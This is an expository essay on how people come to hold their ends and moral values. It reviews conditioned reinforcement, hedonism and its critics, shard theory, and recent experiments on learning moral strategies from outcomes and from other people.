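Children may be able to acquire ends by watching others. Rigoli describes an experiment by Arenson with three groups of children. The first group performed an action, saw a visual cue and received a reward. The second only watched other children do this, and the third saw neither cue nor reward. Later, the first two groups were more likely than the third to do something that produced the cue, even though no reward followed. But unlike the researchers who studied the rats, Arenson did not devalue the reward before this test, so the children who had watched may have wanted the cue only because they expected something good to follow.

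People might also adopt an end simply because someone else pursues it, without seeing any reward. Rigoli calls this *imitative incentive learning* and considers a study by Greer and Singer-Dudek the best evidence for it. Children aged three to five earned a plastic disc for each correct answer on a task. The discs were presumably neutral, since they didn't affect the children's performance. The children then watched other children receive discs, but couldn't see what those children were doing to get them. Afterwards, the discs improved their performance on another task.

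Rigoli infers that the disc had become an end in itself, since the children had never seen it lead to anything else. That inference is a little too quick, because a child who sees an adult handing out discs to others may well suspect that discs are good for something, or that getting one means the adult is pleased. A test like the one with the spoiled sugar water would help here too. For example, researchers could first show the children that discs can't be exchanged for anything and that no adult cares who has them.

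The evidence from adults is weaker. In one study, reading about someone trying to earn money made people pursue money harder, but only if they were already interested in money, so the reading seems to have activated an end they already had. In another, people chose between smaller rewards soon and larger ones later. They then made the same kind of choice for a partner, with feedback about what the partner preferred. When they chose for themselves again, their preferences had shifted towards the partner's. They may have adopted the partner's ends, but the feedback may also have rewarded them for choosing as the partner would.

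If people adopt ends from others, their values depend partly on whom they watch. Research on imitation finds that people are more likely to copy someone who resembles them, has high status or is skilled at the activity, and Rigoli and Lennon conjecture that the same is true of adopting ends. Two identical children might then develop different values because one admired a grandmother who kept the family together and the other admired an uncle who had gone to sea.

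### From small rewards to ultimate values

Loyalty is much more abstract than a visual cue or a plastic disc. Rigoli acknowledges that nobody has shown how an abstract idea could come to be valued for its own sake through conditioned reinforcement, and suggests that the brain might generalise. Someone who has won approval for attending religious services, wearing traditional clothes and deferring to their parents may infer that these are all ways of "respecting tradition", and then pursue tradition in new situations. Joan could have developed her loyalty in the same way, from defending her brother and visiting her grandmother.

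Rigoli's earlier theory of ultimate values describes how a person might settle on one. Its hierarchy has built-in experiences at the bottom, things that bring those experiences only in a particular setting in the middle, and general goals at the top. Without the person's awareness, the brain works out how often each of several candidate values would lead to rewarding experiences across many settings, and selects the best.

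The worked example is again Alexander the Great, who has to choose between conquest, philosophy and luxury. Each would have him do different things in different places, and each of those things has some chance of bringing a rewarding experience such as admiration:

| Setting | Conquest | Philosophy | Luxury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battlefield | Charge the enemy: 0.9 | Flee: 0.2 | Flee: 0.2 |
| Palace | Motivate the nobles: 0.4 | Talk to philosophers: 0.4 | Drink: 0.6 |
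| Public square | Parade: 0.9 | Talk to philosophers: 0.5 | Court women: 0.3 |
| Average | 0.73 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

The averages assume that Alexander expects to spend equal time in each setting. The theory then uses Bayes' rule to ask which ultimate value is most probable, given that the outcome is rewarding:

P(ultimate value | reward) = P(ultimate value) × P(reward | ultimate value) ÷ P(reward)

If all three candidates start equally attractive, conquest gets 0.73 ÷ (0.73 + 0.37 + 0.37), or about 0.5, and the other two get about 0.25 each. Rigoli's own figures are 0.7 for conquest, 0.1 for philosophy and 0.2 for luxury, which imply that the candidates don't start equally attractive. Conquest gets the highest figure either way, so Alexander selects it.

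A second prince has the same table but expects a life at court, with 90% of his time in the palace and 5% in each of the other two places. Conquest would bring him a rewarding experience with probability 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.45. Luxury would do so with probability 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.3, or about 0.57, so he selects luxury. The two princes like and dislike the same experiences and agree on what each action would bring in each place, but they end up with different ultimate values because they expect to lead different lives.

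Rigoli supposes that once someone has selected an ultimate value, they pursue it for its own sake in every setting. Alexander keeps thinking about conquest even when he is in the palace, where drinking would be more rewarding. According to the theory, this apparent waste saves effort, because working out the best action in every situation would be impossibly complicated. Someone who never lies will sometimes lose out, but doesn't have to calculate the consequences of each lie. The rule can also persist after it stops being useful. Rigoli and Lennon note that the environment may change so that a learned end no longer leads to any innate reward.

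The theory distinguishes how vigorously people pursue a value from how happy it makes them. Vigour depends on how clearly the chosen value stands out from the alternatives, which Rigoli measures using entropy, a standard gauge of uncertainty. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the entropy is 1.5 bits, close to the maximum of 1.58 for three candidates, so Alexander in the table would pursue conquest half-heartedly. Mood depends on how much reward the chosen value is expected to bring. A believer who thinks every alternative to atoning for sin leads to hell may atone with great energy and still be miserable.

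In Rigoli's account, strong cues can also tempt a person by making one setting so prominent in their mind that they temporarily choose as if it were the only one. A man who cares most about his family may drink when he walks past a bar, then return to his usual priorities. If so, a person's apparent values can change from hour to hour without any new learning.

The theory shows that a shared reward system could in principle support very different ultimate values, but there is still little evidence for it. Rigoli based it on findings about simpler learning and did not test it in an experiment. The numbers in the table are invented. In the theory, basic experience is either rewarding or punishing, with nothing in between, and Rigoli does not explain how people learn the probabilities or come up with the candidates. The theory also makes the strong assumption that a single candidate wins, while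 most people seem to care about several things at once. Rigoli suggests that a later version could give each candidate an influence in proportion to its probability.

It is also unclear how often a person reselects their ultimate values. Rigoli proposes that people are most open to new ones when they are young or when no candidate stands out. If the brain reconsidered its choice every time the expected rewards changed, conquest would behave just like a means, and Alexander would drop it as soon as his soldiers stopped cheering. He might keep conquering long after the admiration had gone if his brain almost never reconsidered, because conquest would then be an end in the full sense.

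## Do learned values still aim at the reward that shaped them?

The Alexander in Rigoli's example might keep conquering long after people have stopped admiring him. A psychological hedonist would say that he was always pursuing pleasure, and that conquest only seems to be an end in itself because he still expects to enjoy it.

### Is pleasure what everyone is after?

On this view, people infer their other desires from a desire for pleasure, so Garson calls it inferential hedonism. The connecting belief is usually that the other thing causes pleasure, but a person might also think of health, for example, as part of happiness.

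One argument for the view that people always aim at pleasure is its simplicity. We can tell a story about pleasure behind any motive, so a single aim could explain everything people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that we could tell similarly ingenious stories that explain everything by a desire for survival or self-improvement.

Bishop Joseph Butler raised the classic objection in 1729. People who want esteem or knowledge want those things themselves, and pleasure usually comes from getting something one already wanted. Peter enjoys repairing his own car partly because he wanted to manage it alone, and without that wish the repair would be a chore. David Hume made the same point about hunger, vengeance and the desire for another person's happiness.

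A hedonist can answer that these desires are not basic, since people have them only because they expect pleasure to follow. This answer is harder to apply to a soldier who chooses a painful death to save her comrades, or a dying man who fights for a few more weeks that he expects to be mostly pain. A hedonist might say the soldier looked forward to an instant of glory, but being able to make up such a story is no reason to believe it. If every choice can be explained this way, no observation could count against hedonism, and once hedonists commit to definite predictions, there are many apparent counterexamples.

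Robert Nozick tried to test this more directly with a thought experiment about a machine that could give you any experiences you liked for the rest of your life. Many people say they would refuse to plug in, which suggests that they want more than pleasant experiences. But they might just distrust the machine or be attached to the life they have.

### Would evolution have produced hedonistic parents?

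Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson looked for a way past this deadlock in *Unto Others* (1998). Parents typically care for their children, and natural selection is presumably the reason. Selection could have given parents an ultimate desire for their children's welfare. Alternatively, it could have given them an ultimate desire only for pleasure, and made them enjoy looking after children. In Garson's reconstruction, Sober and Wilson compare the two designs on three points:

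- Availability: both designs work through beliefs and desires, so our ancestors could have evolved either one about as easily.
- Energy cost: the designs differ only in what the desires are about, and it should take no more calories to want your child to eat than to want to eat yourself.
- Reliability: an altruistic parent only has to notice that the child needs help. A hedonistic parent also has to believe that helping will feel good, and that belief can fail.

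As an example with invented numbers, suppose hedonistic and altruistic parents both notice 95% of the occasions when a child needs help. If hedonists believe that helping will feel good on 98% of the occasions they notice, they help 0.95 × 0.98, or about 93%, of the time, while altruists help 95% of the time. A small gap like this could matter over many generations.

Stich (2007), in *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture*, finds none of Sober and Wilson's arguments convincing. As Garson explains, part of the objection is that selection doesn't always produce the better design. Stich also suggests that the belief that caring for one's children feels good might be too entrenched for any evidence to dislodge. If so, the 98% in the example would become 100%, and hedonists would be as dependable as altruists.

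Garson answers that the hedonistic design still has an extra part that could go wrong, for example through a mutation that stops the belief from developing. That seems right, but nobody has measured how much less reliable this makes the design, and the smaller the difference, the weaker the argument. Stich (2016), in *Why there might not be an evolutionary explanation for psychological altruism*, raises a more basic doubt. If people get altruistic motives by absorbing the norms of their culture, comparing two inherited designs may miss where those motives come from.

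### Pleasure as what keeps a desire going

Garson accepts Sober and Wilson's argument as good but not decisive evidence against inferential hedonism. The argument doesn't apply to reinforcement hedonism, the claim that ultimate desires can be about anything but last only if they are associated with pleasure. Maintaining desires in some other way would require different machinery in the brain, and we can't assume that machinery would take the same resources to run.

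The reinforcement view allows for ultimate desires for someone else's welfare. Suppose Joan wants her mother to recover from an operation. Her mother's recovery would satisfy that desire even if Joan never heard about it and so never felt glad. The desire is therefore about her mother, regardless of what sustains it.

The view can also explain why someone might want something they don't expect to enjoy. Someone may take pleasure in imagining revenge while knowing that carrying it out would make them miserable. Inferential hedonism has trouble explaining this desire, because the person lacks the belief that is supposed to produce it.

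Garson took the idea from LaFollette's *The Truth in Psychological Egoism*, which keeps one part of egoism, the claim that people continue an activity only if it satisfies what they take to be their own interests. For evidence, Garson cites the neuroscientist Anthony Dickinson, who thinks two systems control behaviour. One consists of reflexes, habits and learned associations, and stays close to the body's needs. The other uses beliefs and goals, and can adopt goals that harm the body. According to Dickinson's "hedonic interface theory", pleasure and pain connect the two by changing how much the second system values a goal. Rats that became ill hours after drinking sugar water still sought it the next time, and lost interest only once they tasted it and felt sick.

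An inferential hedonist could say that the rats wanted pleasure and had learned that sugar water no longer provided it. Garson concedes this, so Dickinson's theory supports reinforcement hedonism only for someone who has already rejected inferential hedonism. The theory also leaves open whether something besides pleasure can sustain a desire. Garson has no argument against that possibility and considers it perhaps the strongest objection to reinforcement hedonism.

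### Wanting without liking

Research by the neuroscientist Kent Berridge suggests that wanting something and liking it can change independently. Wanting seems to depend mainly on a pathway that uses dopamine, and liking on receptors for the brain's own opioids and cannabinoids. Berridge hypothesizes that in addiction, repeated drug use makes the dopamine pathway oversensitive, so the craving outlasts the pleasure. Similarly, some people with Parkinson's disease compulsively take extra L-DOPA, a medicine that the brain turns into dopamine, although they don't greatly enjoy it and may know that they don't.

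The separation is clearer in rats. Robinson and Berridge (2013) taught rats to avoid a cue that came before an unpleasantly salty solution, then made them severely short of salt. The rats approached the cue straight away, before they could discover that salt now tasted good. Past pleasure can't explain why they wanted something they had only ever disliked, though an appetite for salt may be a special case that evolution built in.

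These findings are weaker evidence against inferential hedonism than they may seem, because an addict may still expect a pleasure that no longer comes. As of 2016, Garson knew of no well-documented case of a person strongly wanting something while expecting no pleasure from it. The findings are a bigger problem for reinforcement hedonism, since dopamine might strengthen desires without pleasure. Williams proposes a compromise, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia, in which pleasure and pain drive one motivational pathway in the brain and reflection drives another.

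### Motives that outlive their origins

Psychologists argued about whether learned motives stay tied to their sources long before they could study dopamine. *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (Allport, 1937) describes a sailor who first went to sea to earn a living. He later became a wealthy banker who no longer needed a sailor's wages, yet he longed for the sea more than ever. Allport thought the connection between the old motive and the new one was purely historical, just as a tree grows from a seed but no longer gets nourishment from it.

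Allport also described a woman who looks after an unwanted baby because she is afraid of what the neighbours will say. She comes to love him, and stands by him when he turns out to be a criminal who drains her savings and embarrasses her in front of those neighbours. If she were still acting out of fear of what they would say, she would give him up.

Allport's experimental evidence was more modest. People tend to return to interrupted tasks, even trivial ones. Rats trained to take a long route to food kept using it for a while after learning a shorter one. In another study, an experimenter irritated rats' ears with collodion, a sticky solution. A month later the rats were still making many cleaning movements, although a microscope showed no trace of irritation. These results show that a habit can outlast its cause for weeks, but not that it can become an end in itself or last a lifetime.

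William McDougall, another psychologist, objected that if skills could turn into motives, the most practised skills should be the strongest motives, yet adults don't usually walk or get dressed for its own sake. Allport replied that an activity motivates people until they complete or master it. Toddlers practise walking for its own sake and stop practising once they can do it well. Nobody completes or masters art, science or love, so these can motivate a person for life. The same is presumably true of loyalty to one's family.

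Allport believed that functional autonomy, in which a motive persists after its original reward is gone, refuted egoism. But the former sailor in his example, now a banker, may long for the sea because he enjoys remembering it. His motive may therefore still depend on a reward, and reinforcement hedonism doesn't require that reward to be the original one. To refute that view, Allport would have needed an example of an end that persisted without any pleasure to support it, including the pleasure of imagining.

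*An empirical basis for psychological egoism* (Slote, 1964) argues that egoism may have a basis in the facts of psychology. It draws on the learning theories of the psychologists Clark Hull and B. F. Skinner, who held that reinforcement builds all our higher motives out of a few unlearned and basically selfish drives, such as hunger, thirst and sex, and that the higher motives never become independent of those drives.

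The rats kept working for a cue after researchers had spoiled the sugar water, which is some evidence against Hull and Skinner. Even if they were right that a learned motive depends on reward, the motive need not aim at that reward. The egoism that learning theory could support is therefore closer to Garson's reinforcement hedonism than to traditional egoism.

### Shard theory and the juice pouch

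Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's shard theory reaches a conclusion similar to Allport's and tries to explain how the brain gets there. It rests on three assumptions:

- The fine wiring of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, starts out more or less random, and learning shapes it.
- The brain constantly predicts what it will sense and think next, and corrects itself when it is wrong. In doing so it builds a model of the world.
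- Inborn circuits produce rewards, which strengthen the thoughts and actions that led to them.

Pope and Turner imagine a baby whose inborn circuits reward her for tasting sugar when she is hungry. She happens to pick up a pouch of apple juice and drink some. Credit assignment strengthens whatever in her brain led her to do this. After a few repetitions, she reflexively reaches for a pouch when she sees one in front of her, but she can't yet get one that is behind her.

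Later, her predictions have given her a rough model of the room, including things she can't currently see. One day there is juice behind her, and she happens to turn round, see it and drink it. The reward makes her more likely to turn round when she thinks juice is behind her. As these small lessons build up, they connect with her growing ability to plan and form a juice shard, a collection of influences that push her towards plans that she expects to end with her drinking juice.

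Pope and Turner call this pushing "bidding". They guess that most shards are about as purposeful as a thermostat, and they don't picture them as little people inside the head. A shard has the most influence in situations like the ones that formed it. Suppose Joan is deciding whether to visit her parents on Sunday or finish some work. While her mother is on the phone, her family shard might bid 5 for the visit and her work shard 3 against it, so she agrees to go. At her desk, the bids might be 2 for and 4 against, so she would refuse.

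Pope and Turner use the same idea to explain why many people would ruin an expensive pair of shoes to save a child drowning in front of them but wouldn't give the same amount to save a child far away. Most people learned to help others face to face, so seeing a child in danger activates the relevant shards more strongly than knowing about one far away. This is plausible, but people may also be more confident that they can save the nearby child, or more afraid of being blamed for not trying.

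Pope and Turner also use the juice example to argue that people do not maximise reward. When the baby got her reward, her brain was representing juice, not her sugar circuit, so credit assignment strengthened thoughts about juice and she came to value juice. If someone later offers her an electrode that would stimulate the sugar circuit directly, she can foresee that she would drink less juice with it, so her juice shard weighs against accepting it. Pope and Turner accept that people can also come to value pleasure itself, but they think that even self-proclaimed hedonists have other values.

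### From the same reward to different values

If this is right, the same sweet taste could make Joan more likely to ask for help, because she got her juice from her grandmother, and Peter more likely to manage alone, because he climbed on a chair and opened the fridge. Thousands of such episodes, with approval and comfort as rewards as well as sugar, might start to make Joan loyal and Peter independent.

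*Shard Theory*, an overview from within the research programme, suggests that the process might be crude in a baby, with inborn circuits simply strengthening everything that had become active in the brain during the 30 seconds before a reward. Many things that regularly come before a reward would then gain some value, and these would vary between households. Random twitches would mostly drop out because they don't reliably lead to reward.

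Small differences could grow once a child can plan. In one of the overview's examples, someone turns down a top law school because they dislike their own egoistic streak and expect life there to strengthen it. Peter might refuse a comfortable job in the family firm because he fears getting used to it. He would then miss experiences that might have changed him, just as the learners in the sampling trap did when they stopped asking for help. A reliable record could correct those learners' mistaken forecast, but Peter may have predicted the job's effects correctly, and better information would not make him want those effects.

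### Objections to shard theory

A theory that allows almost any set of values, given a suitable history, is hard to test. Pope and Turner say it rules out, for example, people becoming timid when surrounded by tall sunflowers, since nothing in ordinary life would have rewarded this. That is a weak test, because nobody believed people did this anyway. If they did, someone could probably invent a history to explain it.

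The paper also replies that people's values do vary widely, so a correct theory should allow for that, and that the best way to refute its theory is to challenge the assumptions. The theory would be undermined if the brain did not learn by reinforcement, or if evolution had built separate mental modules for particular values. This is a reasonable way to try to refute the theory, but confirming all three assumptions would not confirm its main conclusion, because they could all be true of someone who wanted nothing but pleasure.

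Some observations already seem hard for the theory to explain. The authors concede that inborn mechanisms better explain the behaviour of the salt-starved rats, and of mothers who immediately care for their first newborn without having learned to. The overview adds that people get better with age at recognising which of their past actions were mistakes, sometimes long afterwards and without any new punishment. A crude inborn circuit should not be able to use that kind of hindsight. The overview says that puzzles like this one "might well falsify the theory", and that the theory will probably not work out.

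Another complaint is that the true parts of shard theory are old and the new parts are confused. Allport had argued in 1937 that motives keep only a historical link to their origins. Neuroscientists had already described the brain of the lamprey, a parasitic fish, as a set of regions that bid for control of the body, with the strongest bid winning. Economists had proposed that people construct their preferences on the spot, depending on context. Pope and Turner acknowledge the resemblance to the economists' work but say that theirs addresses a different question, which is how experience produces such preferences. These precedents don't make the theory false, but evidence for the older ideas is not evidence for what Pope and Turner added, which is mainly the claim about what credit assignment strengthens.

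Later critics have argued that the structure of the brain matters more than the theory allows. A dog that had all of a child's experiences would not grow up with a child's values. Defenders answer that no dog could have those experiences, and that brain structure affects values mainly by determining what is rewarding and what the animal can do. Deafness, for example, should influence a person's values in much the same way whether its cause is in the ear or the brain. Defenders thereby concede a lot, because people also differ in what they find rewarding and what they can do. Part of the difference between Joan and Peter could therefore come from their brains, even if reinforcement formed all their values. Critics have also pointed to evidence that genes influence people's values, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that values come only from experience.

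The objection most relevant to hedonism is that adults can reflect on reward. The juice argument depends on the baby learning about juice before she learns anything about reward, but adults already know that some things make them feel good, and they can plan accordingly. If someone is thinking "this will feel good" when a reward arrives, the theory implies that credit assignment should strengthen that thought too. The thought might even become unusually strong, because it can come before rewards of every kind, while the thought of juice comes before only a few. The juice example shows how a person could come to value things other than reward, but not how far adults come to aim at pleasure.

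Pope and Turner also left several topics for later work, including moral reasoning, imitation and how people absorb values from their culture. People get many of their long-term goals in these ways, and it is unclear how much this depends on rewards they have received themselves.

An experiment could at least test the claim about credit assignment. Researchers could give two groups of children the same sweets for building the same tower, but get one group to think about building it for a friend and the other to think about building it without help. Once the sweets had stopped and the children knew no more were coming, the researchers could offer both groups a new task and see who chose to help someone and who chose to work alone. Shard theory predicts that the groups would differ even though their rewards were the same. The researchers would also need a third group that had the same conversations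 but got no sweets, because children might pick up what the adult seemed to approve of even without a reward.

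## Has experience been shown to change people's moral values?

The tower experiment would test whether rewards can change what children care about. Psychologists have already run related experiments in which adults make a moral decision, see how it turned out, and then make another.

### Learning from how decisions turn out

*Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* (Maier, Cheung and Lieder, 2025) reports four experiments with 2,328 people, nearly all in Britain. Each person read 13 dilemmas, adapted from real events, in which a moral rule favoured one option and cost–benefit reasoning favoured the other. Cost–benefit reasoning here means weighing up the most obvious consequences. In one dilemma, a ferry is sinking, and a man who seems frozen by fear or cold is blocking the rope ladder to the deck. Pushing him off will probably kill him, but the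 people below will be able to escape.

After each choice, participants read what happened next, which depended on the group the researchers had randomly assigned them to. In the cost–benefit group, the option that cost–benefit reasoning favoured always turned out well, and following the rule always turned out badly. In the rule group, the outcomes were reversed. For example, pushing the man off the ladder saved the remaining passengers in the cost–benefit group, but in the rule group the ladder fell with him and everyone below died.

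Following the rule meant doing nothing in some dilemmas, but in five it meant acting, for example by quitting a job that involved experiments on animals. Participants therefore couldn't get good results just by learning always to act or always to hold back.

In the first experiment, with 387 people, the share choosing the cost–benefit option rose from 52% to 68% in the cost–benefit group and fell from 56% to 44% in the rule group. In the other three experiments, people also shifted towards whatever had worked. Participants rated how morally right an action was, and these ratings changed less reliably than their choices. In the second experiment, the change in ratings was not statistically significant.

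Maier and colleagues think that many participants were learning about ways of deciding, rather than about particular actions. On this view, someone who pushes the man and regrets it learns to be wary of calculating consequences, as well as of pushing people off ladders. In one of their models, the person estimates how often each strategy works:

estimated chance of a good outcome = (*a* + good outcomes so far) ÷ (2*a* + all outcomes so far)

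The number *a* sets how firmly the person expects good and bad outcomes to be equally likely at the start. If *a* is 2, both strategies start at 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5. After four good outcomes from cost–benefit reasoning and two bad ones from following rules, the estimates are 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75 and 2 ÷ 6 = 0.33. The model then turns the gap between them into a probability of using cost–benefit reasoning:

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−τ × gap))

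The number τ (tau) sets how strongly the person favours the strategy that looks better. With τ at 2, a gap of 0.42 gives a probability of about 70%, up from 50% at the start.

Models of learning about strategies best described 86 to 93% of the cost–benefit group in the last three experiments, but only 28 to 42% of the rule group. Most of the others in the rule group seemed to learn whether acting or not acting worked better. Maier and colleagues suggest that the groups differed because cost–benefit reasoning is a single strategy, while the relevant rule changed from one dilemma to the next. For example, learning that honesty leads to good results does not help much in deciding what to do on a sinking ferry. Their explanation is plausible, but they haven't yet tested it by keeping the rule the same throughout.

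### How far the lesson carried, and how long it lasted

After the dilemmas, participants answered a general questionnaire about whether it is acceptable to harm some people for the greater good, which psychologists usually treat as measuring a stable trait. The cost–benefit group accepted such harm more readily than the rule group, by 0.56, 0.42 and 0.52 standard deviations in the first three experiments. These effects are sizeable for such a short exercise, but even with a gap of 0.56, the two groups' scores overlap by about 78%. On a questionnaire about sticking to moral rules, the gap was only about 0.2 standard deviations.

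The effect on how people divided real money was smaller still. In the second experiment, 380 people each divided £200 between two medical charities, knowing that the researchers would carry out one randomly chosen person's decision. One charity promotes trials in which researchers deliberately infect healthy volunteers to speed up vaccine development. The other supports conventional research. The cost–benefit group gave the first charity an average of £98 and the rule group gave it £87, a gap of 0.17 standard deviations that was barely statistically significant. In the third experiment, 834 people made three such decisions, and the average effect was not significant.

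Maier and colleagues did find clear effects on donations among people who seemed to have learned about strategies. This is weaker evidence because the researchers identified these people from choices made after the random assignment. Many more of them were also in the cost–benefit group, so the people being compared may have differed in ways unrelated to the outcomes they saw.

The fourth experiment tested whether participants were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The questionnaires and donation decisions came in what looked like an unrelated study from another university, on average about two hours after the dilemmas. Of the 727 people who took part in both and passed the checks, those who seemed to have learned about strategies again showed the effects. Maier and colleagues had planned to test only this group for effects. A wish to please the researchers therefore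 probably doesn't explain the results. But two hours is a short time for a change in someone's values, and nearly a quarter of the participants started the later study within ten minutes.

### New ends or better means?

Participants rated each outcome from extremely bad to extremely good, and those ratings determined what counted as a success in the models. The experiments therefore show people learning how to get results they already considered good. In the ferry scenario, the good ending for both groups was that the man dies and the remaining passengers live. In the rule group's version, he loses his footing after the participant decides not to push him. Both groups could have wanted the same outcome and learned different lessons about how to bring it about.

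Two further measures from the second experiment support this reading. In new dilemmas, the cost–benefit group thought that acting on cost–benefit reasoning was more likely to end well than doing nothing, and the rule group thought it was less likely to, so their forecasts had changed. The researchers also asked participants to imagine being an actor who points a fake gun at someone's face and pulls the trigger. If breaking rules had become more unpleasant in itself for the rule group, they should have felt worse about this harmless act, but the two groups felt much the same (a gap of 0.06 standard deviations).

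Maier and colleagues distinguish ethical theories, which concern what we should value, from strategies for achieving it. They suggest that some people may have come to insist on following rules regardless of the consequences because rules had good consequences for them. In that sense, "everyone might be a consequentialist learner". If so, Joan and Peter could settle some of their moral disagreements by comparing their experiences.

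The donations are harder to explain as a difference in forecasts, because both groups had read that the trials with deliberate infection break a moral rule but probably save more lives. The rule group might have given less because not harming people had come to matter more to them. But in their dilemmas, following a rule had always turned out well and breaking one for the greater good had always turned out badly, so they may not have believed that the trials would save more lives.

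Several tests would give better evidence that people's ends had changed:

- The researchers could tell participants that they had written both endings in advance and assigned them by chance, and then check whether the groups still differed.
- They could ask participants to choose between outcomes that were fully described and certain, so that forecasts no longer mattered.
- If a reward had produced the change, they could make clear that the reward had stopped for good.
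- They could test the same people again months later.

If the groups still differed after all of these tests, the difference would be hard to attribute to beliefs about consequences. None of the four experiments included tests like these.

### A mental model or a habit?

A learned end might begin as a habit of repeating what has worked without considering why. The 13 dilemmas were not well suited to separating habits from forecasts, so Tahmasebi, Maier and colleagues, in *Disentangling Model-Based and Model-Free Moral Learning*, gave 130 people a single dilemma 125 times. A runaway wagon carries explosives and dangerous pathogens, and the participant directs it left or right. Going left sends it to a city's reservoir, where an explosion would infect about 100 people and kill about 2% of them. Going right would probably kill a colleague working on a closed track. Moral rules favour going left,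 and cost–benefit reasoning favours going right.

A computer carries out the order 70% of the time and sends the wagon down the other track 30% of the time. Either track can lead to a good or bad outcome, and the chances of each change gradually during the experiment.

Suppose a participant chooses left, but the computer sends the wagon right and nobody is harmed. A habit learner becomes more likely to choose left again because that choice came before a good outcome. Someone using a mental model realises that the right-hand track was safe. She knows the wagon has a 0.7 chance of going right if she chooses right and a 0.3 chance if she chooses left. If she now values the wagon going right at 0.5 and going left at 0, choosing right is worth 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 and choosing left is worth 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, so she switches to right.

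| Where the wagon went | Outcome | Habit favours | Mental model favours | How often participants repeated their choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As directed | Good | Repeating | Repeating | 90.2% |
| As directed | Bad | Switching | Switching | 87.0% |
| The other way | Good | Repeating | Switching | 88.6% |
| The other way | Bad | Switching | Repeating | 88.7% |

The outcome affected people's next choice when the wagon went as directed, but not when it went the other way, as one would expect if the two kinds of learning roughly cancelled out. Tahmasebi and colleagues fitted a model that combined both kinds, which gave the mental model an average weight of 45% and habit 55%. But the effects on behaviour were small. People repeated their previous choice almost nine times out of ten whatever had happened, and the clearest difference was about three percentage points.

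Because the dilemma never changed, participants may have been learning which key to press instead of which moral strategy to trust. The finding still suggests that habits play some part in moral choices. *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others* (Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the brain may be especially quick to make avoiding harm a habit, since harming others is usually forbidden. This might be how a rule such as "do not kill" comes to feel binding even to someone who can't explain its purpose.

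### The same lessons, with different weights

In the experiments so far, participants only had to learn which choice led to a good result. But people often disagree about which result is better. In *Neuro-computational mechanisms and individual biases in action-outcome learning under moral conflict*, Fornari, Ioumpa and colleagues (2023) had 79 people choose repeatedly between two symbols online. One symbol usually earned the participant more money and gave another person a painful electric shock, while the other usually earned less money and gave a painless shock. Participants saw the other person's face in recorded videos.

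Everyone had to learn the same probabilities, but 29 people came to favour the considerate symbol, 24 favoured the lucrative one, and 26 had no clear preference. Fornari and colleagues represent the difference with a weight *w* between 0 and 1:

worth of a symbol = *w* × expected money + (1 − *w*) × expected effect on the other person

High money and a painless shock each count as +1, and low money and a painful shock each count as −1. At 80% reliability, the lucrative symbol has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for money and −0.6 for the other person's shock. It is worth 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.36 to someone who puts a weight of *w* = 0.8 on money, and −0.36 to someone with *w* = 0.2. In a second group of 27 people, those who put less weight on money also gave up more money to spare someone pain in a separate task. The weight therefore seems to reflect something participants brought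 with them, but the experiment doesn't show where that came from.

After ten choices, Fornari and colleagues sometimes announced that there would be no more money, or no more shocks. When the outcome a person cared about most disappeared, their preference for the usual symbol quickly fell to around 50%. People had apparently not become attached to the symbol itself, although ten trials may be too few for such an attachment to form. Rats, by contrast, kept working for a cue after researchers had spoiled the sugar water it signalled.

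Participants also learned less about the outcome they cared less about. For both shocks and money, the two symbols' chances of bringing the outcome differed by 60 percentage points. The considerate participants estimated this difference to be 18 points larger for shocks than for money, while the lucrative participants estimated it to be 9 points larger for money than for shocks. If the same thing happens in ordinary life, a person who cares little about others' pain will notice less of it and have fewer chances to learn from it.

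Attention may have lasting effects for the same reason. According to UC Irvine's *Learning How to Make Moral Decisions* (2026), a summary of a talk by Lieder, people who attend to how their past actions affected distant strangers learn to give strangers more weight in later decisions, while people who attend mainly to effects on their own group become more tribal. Two people could therefore learn different priorities from the same decision with the same results.

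### Learning to care from other people

People can learn moral rules from feedback alone. In *Moral decision-making ‘on the fly’*, participants learned arbitrary new rules within 30 trials and kept applying them after the feedback stopped. But the same researchers found that participants abandoned a rule when it conflicted with getting the best overall result. These participants apparently did not yet value the rule for its own sake enough for it to compete with their existing values.

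Other people's opinions may change more than a person's immediate choices. Calcott and Cushman (2025), in *Social Learning Shapes Moral Strategy Selection*, compared two explanations of why people change their moral strategies after learning what others think. Others' judgements might sway the choice of the moment, or they might change the value the person assigns to each moral option. The second explanation fitted better because the changes persisted. However, the value assigned to an option can be a prediction of how well it will serve the person's ends, so it can change without a change in those ends.

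Zhou, Han and colleagues (2024), in *The social transmission of empathy relies on observational reinforcement learning*, studied feelings instead of choices. In their main experiment, 52 women watched videos of people receiving painful electrical stimulation and rated how bad it made them feel. They then saw ratings that supposedly came from another observer. These ratings were consistently higher than their own for half the women and lower for the other half.

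The women's own ratings moved in the same direction. The change carried over to videos of new people, shown without anyone else's ratings. Activity in a brain region involved in empathy also changed. Women who had seen the higher ratings were willing to spend an average of 26 minutes helping the person in pain, up from 21 before. Those who had seen the lower ratings did not become significantly less willing to help. Two further experiments produced the same changes in ratings. Ratings from a computer had a weaker influence, so the women were not merely copying high or low numbers.

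These women had not learned a better way of achieving anything, so this looks more like a change in what they cared about. However, those who saw the higher ratings also came to believe that the stimulation hurt more, which could have made them feel worse about it even if their concern for others stayed the same. That can't explain why empathy fell in the other group, who thought the stimulation hurt as much as before. But all the tests took place in one session, and all the participants were women.

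Experience can also change whose suffering matters to people. In *How learning shapes the empathic brain*, a member of another social group gave something up to help participants. After only a few such experiences, participants' brains responded more strongly to the suffering of people in that group. The participants might have come to care about these people for their own sake, or learned that the group was friendlier than they had thought.

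### When someone else's happiness pays

The best candidate for a change in what people value for its own sake comes from research on conditioned reinforcement. *Reward Association With Mental States Shapes Empathy and Prosocial Behavior* describes four online experiments with 1,500 American adults. The researchers made another person's happiness predict the participant's own winnings, to test whether people can learn to value that happiness itself and not just a particular sign of it, such as a smile.

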